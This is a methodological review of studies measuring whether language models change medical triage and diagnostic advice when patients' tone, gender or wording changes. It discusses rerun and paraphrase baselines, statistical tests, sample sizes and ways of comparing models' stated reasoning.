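When patients' messages included a few added intensifiers, the physicians' majority answer about self-care changed in a quarter of cases. But it also changed in 23% of cases when the researchers swapped the patient's gender, which should not have mattered in the cases the researchers chose. Rather than responding to tone, the physicians were probably reading many borderline cases, in which the answer depends on who reads them. They agreed least on the self-care question, which fits this explanation.

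The study would need a second panel of three physicians reading the unedited version to show whether tone affected the physicians at all, and whether it affected them less than it affected GPT-4o. The rate at which the two panels disagreed about identical text would provide a baseline for physicians, as rerunning the same prompt does for a model.

### Less care in 2025, more care in 2026

*The Medium is the Message* (2025) warns that edits to wording cause models to withhold care, and *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) warns that models recommend too much of it. Both can be true, because the first warning is about changes from a model's earlier answer and the second is largely about how much care models recommend in the first place. A model can send far too many patients to the clinic and still withdraw that advice from some of them when the wording changes.

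Some conflict remains, since the 2026 paper also found that unnecessary care often increased after an edit. The 2025 paper could not have shown this, because it reports only changes towards less care. The studies also used different models and edits, and the 2026 study's outputs were much less random because it used a temperature of 0.1 for four of its five models.

The form of the answer may matter just as much. The 2025 models wrote a full reply and could ask for more information, while the 2026 models had to give three yes-or-no answers. A side experiment for *The MedPerturb Dataset* compared asking the three questions separately with asking them together, with randomness switched off. Between 11% and 21% of answers changed, depending on the model and the question. These changes are as large as most of the tone effects in these studies, though Gourabathina and colleagues describe the outputs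 as largely similar.

It is also possible that the tone edits have no consistent direction. Two examples in the 2026 appendix, both with the uncertain edit, went opposite ways:

- A patient with stomach pain thinks a spicy lunch is probably the reason. In the edited version, the lunch was "possibly spicy" and "could be contributing". All five models recommended no tests for the original and tests for the edited version.
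- A cancer patient has had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. The edit changes "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and Qwen2.5 all stopped recommending both a visit and tests.

The physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions of each case. The models' changes in advice are not completely arbitrary, though. The first edit weakens a harmless explanation for the pain, which makes a test slightly more reasonable, and the second makes the symptom sound milder. Hedging a reassuring fact can be expected to push advice in the opposite direction from hedging a worrying one, and averaging over many messages will hide both effects. The change in advice in the second case is still dangerous, because a cancer patient who has had trouble swallowing for a week needs to be seen, however mildly they describe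 it.

### Tests of newer systems

The models in these studies were already old when the last paper appeared. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other four models in *Sense and Sensitivity* date from 2024 or 2025. Two tests from early 2026 used newer systems, but neither measured the effect of tone separately.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, presented each under 16 conditions, and compared the 960 replies with urgency levels set by three physicians. The American Academy of Family Physicians reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that the tool's advice was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent situations and not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

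Some of the conditions changed the story around the symptoms. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of less urgent advice rose by a factor of 11.7 when family or friends played the symptoms down. If the chance of such advice had been 10%, it would rise to about 57%. This effect is very large, but a relative's view that nothing is wrong is an opinion about the illness, not just a tone of voice.

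*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much the 52% reveals about the tool. The original test restricted how the system could answer, so the new study tested five frontier models on 17 scenarios, both in that restricted format and as ordinary patient messages. Accuracy was 6.4 points higher with the ordinary messages. The models also correctly triaged every trial of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes that ChatGPT Health had sometimes said could wait a day or two. In some cases, having to answer with a single letter seemed to cause the mistake.

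However, in another comparison in the same paper, free-text answers to ordinary messages did slightly worse than the restricted format, and ordinary messages with a fixed set of answers did best. The form of the answer clearly affects measured triage performance, but not always in the same direction. None of the three MIT studies tested the same model on the same tone edits with both forms of answer, so they can't show how much of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results comes from how the researchers asked.

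## Separating an effect of tone from ordinary instability

The frightened message about chest tightness is also longer than the flat one and worded differently, with a plea at the start and "I'm terrified" at the end. If a model gives the two patients different advice, fear may be the reason, but language models also change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, and sometimes when they are given the same prompt again.

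In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues call this the attribution problem. An evaluator can add fear to a prompt only by choosing words for it, and "please help" may affect a model differently from "I can't stop thinking about it". The evaluator therefore always measures the effect of the fear together with the effect of the particular words. Similarly, patients in a drug trial may feel better simply from taking a pill, so researchers give some of them a placebo. Yang and colleagues propose using harmless rewording as the placebo for prompts.

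The small model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 MedQA questions about diagnosis when the patient's gender was swapped, although gender should not have mattered in any of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% when GPT-5.2 reworded one sentence of each question, changing about as much text as the swap had. The difference is about seven questions, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 27% of the time. Without the rewording for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like serious gender bias.

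A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The difference was statistically significant, so gender probably had a slight effect. But the difference amounts to about 13 answers, whereas attributing every change after the gender swap to gender would have given 68.

### Rerunning the same prompt

The simplest baseline is to send the same prompt again and count how often the answer changes. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so some change is normal. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave clinical trial abstracts to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked about the treatment both positively ("Does X work for Y?") and negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). A model judge recorded the direction of the evidence described in each reply.

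The positive and negative questions led to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, while two runs of the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time. Reversing the question therefore explains about 4 of the 28 points of disagreement. Those 4 points may not come from the framing, since the study didn't compare the reversal with a neutral rewording.

Rerunning the same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison, 2025) gives the main reason. Providers process prompts in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are, and the batch size can slightly alter the calculations behind each answer.

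Ordinary instability varies greatly between models. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* tested two models on predicting who would screen positive for depression, with five runs per student at temperature zero. The GPT model's predictions were inconsistent for 62 of 400 students (15.5%) and the Gemini model's for 4. Five runs offer more chances to disagree than the two answers compared in a flip rate, so the 15.5% isn't directly comparable with a flip rate. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, eight model configurations gave the same diagnosis at temperatures of 0 and 0.1 in 97.5% of comparisons.

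Rerunning the same prompt would be a poor control for tone even if every rerun gave the same answer. Suppose a model gives "seek care" a probability of 0.52 and always outputs the more likely answer. Every rerun produces "seek care", so the baseline flip rate from resampling is zero, but even a tiny edit could flip the answer. An evaluator who compared a frightened version of the prompt with this baseline would attribute a flip to fear when moving a comma might also have caused it.

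Computing noise also matters most in these borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that run-to-run variation is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so evaluators who use probabilities instead of answers should still rerun some prompts.

Evaluators can use a permutation test to check whether an edit changes answers more than a rerun does. Suppose the model recommends care in 8 of 10 runs of the calm message and 4 of 10 runs of the frightened one. The evaluator pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and repeats this many times. About 17% of these splits produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, so this case alone is weak evidence that the edit changed the model's answers.

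Yang and colleagues combined 100 cases, using the average Jensen-Shannon divergence as the measure of the gap and 10,000 random deals:

*p* = (1 + number of deals with a divergence at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of deals)

Cases in which all 20 answers match add nothing to this test. For Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of the two models, answers differed in as few as 7 of the 100 cases.

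A model can give consistent results when a prompt is rerun and still depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, a non-clinical study, measured how differently models rate humans and AI. Results from two halves of the repeated runs correlated at 0.98, but results from different wordings of the prompt correlated at only 0.53 on average.

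### Paraphrasing by the same amount

The paraphrase baseline replaces the rerun with a rewording that should change neither the facts nor the tone. Yang and colleagues measured the share of a message's tokens that the tone edit changed. They then prompted GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original message while changing the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point, and allowed up to 50 attempts.

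Models change more of their answers when a paraphrase changes more of the wording. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about managing at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Using a light paraphrase as the baseline would therefore make almost any tone edit seem to have a large effect.

In Yang and colleagues' study, the measured effect of colourful language depended on the baseline. They compared it with a matched paraphrase and with an otherwise unchanged case that began with the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment". Colourful language changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than the added sentence did, but only 17 points more often than the paraphrase did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 10 points against the added sentence and 2 points against the paraphrase.

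The statistical test depends on the measure. With a divergence, each case has its own pair of values:

*dᵢ* = divergence between original and toned version − divergence between original and paraphrase

A paired t-test then checks whether the average *dᵢ* is greater than zero. The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues compared flip rates with a bootstrap instead. They drew a sample of 100 cases at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, and subtracted the paraphrase flip rate from the tone flip rate. They did this 1,000 times, and the *p*-value is the share of samples in which the difference was zero or negative.

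### The reanalysis of MedPerturb

*The MedPerturb Dataset* concluded that changes of gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human raters. Yang and colleagues reran its edits on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, with both baselines. They compared four edits with matched paraphrases on three triage questions, using five measures (flip rate, mutual information, phi and two divergences). This made 120 tests across the two models.

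Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five concerned colourful language and the 8B model. But the five measures describe the same answers, so these are not five separate discoveries. They come from two conditions: managing at home and visits. The table counts conditions instead of tests, treating a condition as significant against paraphrases if any of the five measures was:

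| Edit | Exceeds reruns, 8B | Exceeds reruns, 70B | Exceeds paraphrases, 8B | Exceeds paraphrases, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Uncertain | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Colourful | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Of the 24 conditions, 14 had effects larger than the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 effects were not clearly larger than that of a paraphrase. This weakens the evidence from *The Medium is the Message*, which subtracted only a rerun baseline. Some of the shift it attributes to colourful and uncertain language might have occurred with any rewording of that size.

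The fall from 14 to 2 is due partly to the better baseline and partly to other differences between the tests. The rerun test uses ten sampled answers per prompt, while the paraphrase test uses probabilities or majority votes and addresses a more demanding question. Yang and colleagues say they cannot separate the two causes. They also didn't rerun GPT-4 or Palmyra-Med, so the reanalysis doesn't show whether the original results for those models hold.

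A method that rejects nearly everything might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues added a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender again but asked "Is this patient male?", a question whose answer should change. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model in 96%, and all five measures showed an effect. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (*p* = 0.046).

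The positive control offers limited reassurance, because a method that can detect an 84-point excess over paraphrasing might still miss a 5-point one. Yang and colleagues' simulated edits are more informative. Edits with no effect of their own raised a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%. But at moderate strength, only the divergences detected the effect reliably, while the flip rate, phi and mutual information mostly missed it. Those three measures account for 72 of the 120 tests, most of which probably had little chance of detecting an effect.

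Yang and colleagues also applied their method to DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions about people of different races, ages and genders. Describing the person as Black instead of white changed Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of a favourable answer by one unit. However, none of the 14 comparisons, including this one, showed a statistically significant effect when compared with paraphrasing.

### Whether the paraphrases were harmless

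The main objection to the paraphrase baseline is that a paraphrase may also change the clinical case. Yang and colleagues accept this and note that it makes their test too strict, because tone must then have a larger effect than a real change of meaning.

One of their printed examples shows how this can happen. It starts from the Reddit post by a woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The colourful edit had made the post much longer, so the paraphrase had to be long too. The paraphrase describes the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which she never wrote, and ends by asking whether she should "consider this urgent". Though supposedly neutral, it also turns her casual post into formal prose. A model that changed its advice after reading the paraphrase might be reacting to the new detail, the mention of urgency or the formality.

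The colourful and uncertain edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, and few paraphrases changed as much. Of the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the text, nearly all of them tone edits, only 43 had a paraphrase within the intended range. For the other 153, the paraphrases changed too little.

Yang and colleagues argue that using smaller paraphrases makes their null results more convincing, since the effect of a tone edit should more easily exceed that of a smaller paraphrase. That would be true if the paraphrases left the case unchanged, but a short addition about urgency can affect a model's answer more than a long string of synonyms. On the visit question, the paraphrases flipped 10 percentage points more of Llama 3.1 70B's answers than the hedged versions did, despite changing less text overall. Some of the paraphrases probably altered the case. Evaluators should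 therefore check the facts in paraphrases as carefully as those in tone edits, and also check that the paraphrases keep the original tone.

If frightened patients write longer messages, part of fear's effect on the model comes from the extra length. Matching the amount of change, by comparing their messages with equally long neutral ones, removes that part. This is right for an evaluator who wants to separate the effect of fear from that of length, but it underestimates how differently the model treats frightened patients in practice.

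### An effect that runs in one direction

None of the five measures in the reanalysis shows which way the advice moved. If fear produced 12 flips in one direction and 3 in the other, and a paraphrase produced 7 and 8, as in the earlier worked example, a test that compares flip rates would find no effect of fear because both total 15.

The DiscrimEval result may hide a similar effect. The full unit of log-odds is an average shift over 70 scenarios, so the shifts must have tended in one direction, because random reactions to wording would partly cancel out. Yang and colleagues have a regression method for directional effects that worked for gender and occupation, but they did not apply it to the tone edits in MedPerturb.

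An evaluator who has neutral paraphrases can use a simple test of whether fear moves advice towards staying at home more than neutral rewording does. The evaluator applies McNemar's test directly to the answers for the frightened version and the paraphrase. This doesn't require the original, because the shift from the original to the frightened version, minus the shift from the original to the paraphrase, equals the difference between the frightened version and the paraphrase. The test would still work with a model that recommends care to nearly everyone.

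### Unreliable advice and biased advice

Gourabathina and colleagues ran their later analysis only on cases where physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the edit. This partly addresses the objection that the edits changed the illness, but it doesn't rule out general instability, because a model that reacts to every rewording would also react in these cases. DeepSeek-R1 seems to be such a model, since its accuracy fell by about 14 points whatever the edit.

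The study's gender edits could serve as a makeshift baseline. GPT-4o lost three times as much accuracy under the tone edits as under the gender edits, which suggests some effect of tone. But swapping a patient's gender may change only one word, and larger edits change more answers regardless of their content. Isolating the effect of tone would require comparing the tone edits with neutral rewordings of the same size.

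If someone with new chest tightness writes "I think" twice and the model tells them to stay home, they are in the same danger whether the model reacted to the doubt or would have reacted to any extra words. The raw flip rate measures this danger better than a rate with the paraphrase baseline subtracted, because subtracting a high baseline would make an erratic model look safe.

A claim of bias is different because it compares patients. To say that a model penalises anxious patients, an evaluator has to show that anxious wording affects the model's advice in a way that neutral wording doesn't. If half the rewordings of a calm message also changed the advice, training the model to disregard fear would do little good, and it would make more sense to reduce its sensitivity to wording in general.

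### Plain rewording in clinical models

Several recent studies have measured that general sensitivity directly. For one of the more careful ones, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reword each of 200 medical exam questions in ten ways. Of the 2,000 reworded versions, they kept only the 1,761 that passed checks by language models trained to detect whether one text implies another, by two model judges and by a clinician.

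One study tested 16 small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and read the answers from the models' probabilities, so that they did not vary by chance. On average, a rewording changed between 7% and 17% of answers, depending on the model and the question set. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Models with medical training were not consistently more stable than similar general ones.

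Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes, while expanding abbreviations and switching between active and passive sentences were less disruptive. Retelling a case in a patient's everyday words may therefore change answers before the evaluator adds any emotion. Yun and colleagues found that plain wording made models no more susceptible to positive or negative framing than technical wording did. However, they didn't check whether the plain and technical questions received the same answer, and they gave the models the trial abstracts.

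Alkaeed and colleagues ran their main tests on compressed models and repeated some of the tests at full precision. On one question set, rewording changed 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers when the model was compressed and 3% at full precision. A paraphrase baseline is therefore valid only for the exact version of the model it was measured on.

Results elsewhere vary widely:

- In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 70B gave answers with the same meaning to about 97% of rephrased questions, but a small distilled model managed only 43%. The answers were already in the records, which makes this an easier task than diagnosis.
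- In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 (2B) was the most consistent model across wordings and also the least accurate, at 33% to 44%.
- In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording changed 5% to 22% of answers about how suspicious a mammogram looked and 3% to 38% of answers about breast density. Accuracy moved by at most 5.4 points.
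- In *PSF-Med*, GPT-5-mini flipped on 19.3% of questions about medical images and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.8%. The researchers had picked these 500 questions because many models flipped on them, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower.

There is less evidence on the larger commercial models. Romanou and colleagues tested two on six general benchmarks and reported the drop in accuracy under the most damaging of three kinds of paraphrase. The drop averaged 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They ran each prompt once and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of wording from random variation. Many answers can also flip with little change in accuracy, and newer models have since replaced both. Together, the studies suggest that a tone flip rate of 10 or 15% is unremarkable for a small open model, but the normal rate for the newest systems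 is unknown and has to be measured.

### How many cases a test needs

Many tone experiments use about 100 cases, which gives only a rough estimate of the flip rate. If *p* is the flip rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval by Wilson's method is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 15 flips in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 9% to 23%. With 150 flips in 1,000, it narrows to between 13% and 17%. Running each of the 100 cases ten times makes the answer for each case more certain, but the sample still contains only 100 patients, not 1,000.

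Detecting a difference between the effects of tone and paraphrase can take hundreds of cases. Suppose a fearful tone flips 15% of answers and a neutral rewording flips 10%. If the two kinds of flip are independent, an evaluator needs about 690 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they fall mostly on the same borderline cases, so that the fearful tone also flips 8 of every 10 answers flipped by the neutral rewording, about 280 cases are enough.

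Testing many combinations of edits and questions raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 46%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it in groups of 12, which lowered their threshold to about 0.004. In the example with unrelated flips, the same correction would raise the required number of cases from about 690 to about 1,200.

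The correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. In the reanalysis, hedging appeared to shift Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities on the question about managing at home by more than a paraphrase did (*p* = 0.016), but this fell short of the corrected threshold. The result may have been chance, or a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by choosing one main question and one main measure in advance and treating the other results as exploratory.

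### Showing that a model is stable

A non-significant result doesn't show that tone has no effect. Suppose a fearful tone and a paraphrase each change the model's answers in 15 of 100 cases, independently of each other. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either way. The model might change its answers noticeably more often for frightened patients, and the test would be too small to detect it.

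To support a claim of stability, evaluators need an equivalence test. They first state a margin, the largest difference they would consider harmless, and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

*Compared to What?* contains no equivalence test, but its figures allow a rough one for the gender swap. The swap flipped 0.8 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, and working back from the *p*-value gives a 90% interval of about −1 to +3 points. The swap and the paraphrase therefore had equivalent effects on the small model if the margin is 5 points, but the result would be inconclusive with a margin of 2 points, even with 919 questions.

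Equivalence tests need large samples. If 15% of answers flip under each edit, and flips under one edit are independent of flips under the other, an evaluator needs almost 900 cases for an 80% chance of confirming that the two flip rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, and about 2,400 cases for 3 points. Few of the tone experiments so far have samples close to these sizes.

Evaluators should choose the margin on medical grounds, before they see the results. Five extra changes per 100 patients might be tolerable if they only affect whether someone books a routine appointment this week or next. The same margin would be far too wide for advice about calling an ambulance. For that advice, evaluators should base the margin on the number of patients who lose care they need, not on changes in either direction.

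## Measuring whether the reasoning stays the same

A model can give a calm patient and a frightened one the same advice for different reasons. If both describe chest tightness that comes on with effort and eases with rest, it might tell the calm patient to see a doctor today because that pattern suggests angina, and the frightened one to do the same because panic attacks are treatable. The flip rate and the other answer-level measures would record no change, but the frightened patient may arrive at the appointment asking about anxiety, and a follow-up question to the chatbot could easily lead to different advice.

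Diagnostic reasoning means weighing the findings for and against each condition that might explain them. For example, relief after five minutes' rest is evidence for angina and against a heart attack. Causal reasoning means working out which disease process would produce the findings, and what would change if one of them were absent. Narrowed arteries can supply the heart with enough blood at rest but not when the patient climbs stairs, so the tightness should start with effort and ease with rest. If it persisted at rest, this explanation would no longer fit, and a blocked artery would become more likely.

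Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that medical educators have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning. Their review treats what a model writes as "expressed" reasoning and distinguishes it from how the model produced its answer. Tone tests need this distinction because a model can change its advice and justify the change without mentioning the patient's fear. It might tell the frightened patient to stay at home because the tightness is brief, although the calm patient's tightness was just as brief.

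### Similarity of written explanations

The easiest way to compare two explanations is a similarity score of the kind Romanou and colleagues used for edited prompts. With *u* and *v* as the lists of numbers that represent the two texts, the cosine similarity is:

Similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used this score to test the effect of pronouns, and the method would also work for tone. The study compared GPT-4.1's explanations across three versions of 2,000 medical questions, which used the original pronouns, swapped pronouns or "they". Physicians had also marked the decisive findings in each question, about 12 on average, and the team made further versions that each left out one finding, giving about 23,000 prompts per pronoun setting.

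The average similarity between pronoun versions was 0.84 to 0.86 in the paper's table, though the text gives 0.82. For each comparison, the researchers read 200 pairs with scores close to the lowest 5%. GPT-4.1 based its conclusion on a different finding in about 80% of these pairs, and ordered its reasoning differently in about 80%. The researchers conclude that the reasoning can change with the pronoun even when the diagnosis does not.

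The study has no baseline from rerunning identical prompts, so it can't support that conclusion. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) put the same exam questions to six models ten times each. The average similarity between a model's explanations for the same prompt ranged from 0.66 to 0.89, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 was not one of the six, but a score of 0.85 across pronouns is well within the range that reruns alone can produce.

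The printed examples in *MEDEQUALQA* raise a more serious doubt about whether the paired prompts differed only in their pronouns. In three of the four examples, the final answer changes along with the reasoning, and one explanation relies on a finding that the other never mentions. For a three-year-old with a cough, GPT-4.1 responds to the "they" version by describing an X-ray with signs of trapped air in one lung and recommending a search for an inhaled object. In the swapped version, it calls the X-ray "not shown, but presumably relevant" and recommends asthma treatment. The two prompts probably contained different findings. If so, the model was right to answer differently, and the pronoun did not cause the change.

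Ghosh and colleagues themselves warn that similarity scores may miss differences in clinical reasoning. Two explanations of one case also tend to repeat the same patient history, which raises the score even when their conclusions differ. An evaluator could calibrate the scale by scoring pairs of explanations that clinicians have judged to disagree.

### Which findings the model uses

A more clinical measure compares the findings that each explanation cites. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of findings, their overlap (the Jaccard index) is:

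Overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two lists of five findings that share one item have an overlap of 0.11, because one of the nine distinct items appears in both. Bolla and colleagues asked six models to name three to five key factors with every answer. Across reruns of the same prompt, the overlap averaged only 0.03 to 0.14, even though five of the models gave the same answer more than 80% of the time. Differences in wording probably explain some of the low overlap, since "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect" name the same finding but don't match as text. Even so, without a rerun for comparison, an overlap of 0.1 between a calm and a frightened version wouldn't show that fear had changed the reasoning.

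Evaluators can avoid the wording problem by having physicians mark the decisive findings beforehand, as physicians did for *MEDEQUALQA*, and recording whether each explanation uses each finding. They can then calculate the flip rate from these yes-or-no records.

A model may cite a finding and give it almost no weight. One way to measure the weight is to remove the finding and see how far the log-odds of a diagnosis move:

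*w* = log-odds with the finding − log-odds without it

Suppose a model gives angina a probability of 0.80 for both the calm and the frightened message. Removing the mention of relief at rest lowers this to 0.60 for the calm patient but only to 0.75 for the frightened one. The weights are 0.98 and 0.29, so the model relied on the finding less than a third as much when the patient sounded frightened. Comparing only the model's answers and confidence on the two original messages would not have revealed this difference.

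Models can also be sensitive to the order of the findings. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Kimi-K2.6 and several versions of Qwen3, on 1,050 cases presented one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each. Reordering the early findings changed 29% to 53% of outcomes, depending on the model. But in cases that reached the point of sufficient evidence in both orders, the probabilities at that point were nearly identical, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.009 to 0.044. The order affected when the models committed more than it affected the probabilities they assigned.

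The order of facts matters when testing tone because a frightened patient may well begin with the most alarming symptom. If an evaluator lets the editing model rearrange the facts, the test will measure the combined effect of fear and order.

### Comparing lists of diagnoses

When a model replies with a list of possible diagnoses, evaluators need to know which conditions appeared or disappeared. Li and colleagues compare the model's list, *D*, with three reference lists. *P* contains all plausible diagnoses. Its subset *H* contains the most likely ones, and its subset *S* contains the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss.

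- Plausibility = the share of diagnoses in *D* that appear in *P*.
- Coverage of likely conditions = the share of *H* that appears in *D*.
- Coverage of dangerous conditions = the share of *S* that appears in *D*.
- Breadth = the number of diagnoses in *D*.

Suppose that for the chest message *P* contains angina, heart attack, a clot in the lung, acid reflux, a strained muscle and anxiety. *H* contains angina and reflux, and *S* contains heart attack and the clot. A model might respond like this:

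| | Calm message | Frightened message |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses listed | Angina, heart attack, clot in the lung, reflux, strained muscle, shingles | Anxiety, reflux, strained muscle |
| Plausibility | 83% | 100% |
| Coverage of likely conditions | 100% | 50% |
| Coverage of dangerous conditions | 100% | 0% |
| Breadth | 6 | 3 |

Plausibility alone is misleading, because by that measure the frightened patient received the better list. Coverage alone would be just as misleading, because a model can achieve full coverage by listing every condition, so breadth should be reported with it. Li and colleagues use these measures mainly to study neutral rewrites of patients' messages. None of the four measures accounts for the order of the list, so a model could move angina from first place to last without changing any score. A tone test should therefore also record the rank of each dangerous condition.

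The reference lists come from a vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These models are given only the extracted clinical facts, so the patient's manner should not affect the lists. Two clinicians checked the lists for 50 questions. They seldom agreed that a diagnosis should be removed, but both added at least one condition to 10 of the 50 lists of dangerous conditions. They almost never added the same one, so the lists are incomplete, and even clinicians would not easily agree on what is missing. A second model checks whether differently worded diagnoses match, and the clinicians found that it tended to reject near-matches. If a frightened tone leads a model to write "heart trouble" instead of "angina", the matching step could record a lost diagnosis.

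### Crossing tone with a decisive fact

If a model's explanations and answers stay the same when a patient's tone changes, that is weak evidence of robustness unless they also change when a decisive fact does. A stronger test therefore edits both the tone and the fact. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the factual edits, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In each pair, a small edit to the key findings changes the correct diagnosis.

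One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man with sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath and a family history of collapsed lungs. In the original, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered version, he has had a clot in a deep vein instead, and the correct diagnosis is a clot in the lung. The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of pairs in which the model repeats the original diagnosis for the altered case, counting only pairs where it got the original right.

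| Model | Original right | Both versions right | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.9% | 11.7% | 53.9% |

In pairs where GPT-5 got the original right, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time, switched to the correct one 29% of the time, and chose a third diagnosis 19% of the time. The trap rate doesn't count these third diagnoses, even though GPT-5 reacted to the new fact. GPT-5 also classified its own errors, and people checked some of the labels. The explanation left out the key finding in about 35% of errors, mentioned it but analyzed it too little in 43%, and explained it away in 22%.

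These rates probably overstate how badly the models reason, because the researchers chose cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. A past clot doesn't rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker with that family history, so a doctor would investigate both. Four physicians approved 96% of the pairs they checked, but accepting a proposed diagnosis is easier than choosing it unaided. Votes from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were used to judge which altered cases pointed to the new diagnosis, yet all three models often missed it when tested.

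The full design has four cells: the chest message in a calm or a frightened tone, with tightness that either eases after five minutes or lasts an hour despite rest. Only the lasting tightness calls for an ambulance, whatever the tone. The table gives the share of replies from three invented models that advise an ambulance:

| | Calm, eases | Frightened, eases | Calm, lasts | Frightened, lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
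| Model A | 5% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Model B | 10% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Model C | 5% | 10% | 90% | 40% |

The effect of the fact is the rise from "eases" to "lasts", averaged over the two tones. The effect of tone is the rise from "calm" to "frightened", averaged over the two facts. Model A's score rises 85 points with the fact and 5 with tone, so it responds mainly to the fact. Model B's rises 10 points with the fact and 70 with tone, so it responds mainly to tone. An evaluator who compared only a calm patient with mild symptoms and a frightened patient with severe ones would see both models respond almost perfectly. Ordinary medical conversations probably contain many such pairings, because people in more danger are often more afraid.

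Model C's results show why the averages aren't enough. The model would look stable on an ordinary prompt pair built on the milder case, advising an ambulance 5% and 10% of the time. But the persistent tightness raises that rate by 85 points for the calm patient and by only 30 for the frightened one. The difference, −55 points, is the interaction, and it means the decisive fact has less effect on the model's advice when the patient sounds afraid. If the answers in the four cells vary independently, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many cases as detecting an average effect of the same size.

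No published study appears to have run this full crossing on tone. *MEDEQUALQA* comes closest, crossing pronouns with the removal of single findings, but it reports only the pronoun comparisons. Li and colleagues removed symptoms from exam questions and added anxiety to them, but never both at once. Gourabathina and colleagues looked at cases where the physicians' advice stayed the same after a change of tone, which leaves out the cases where it should change.

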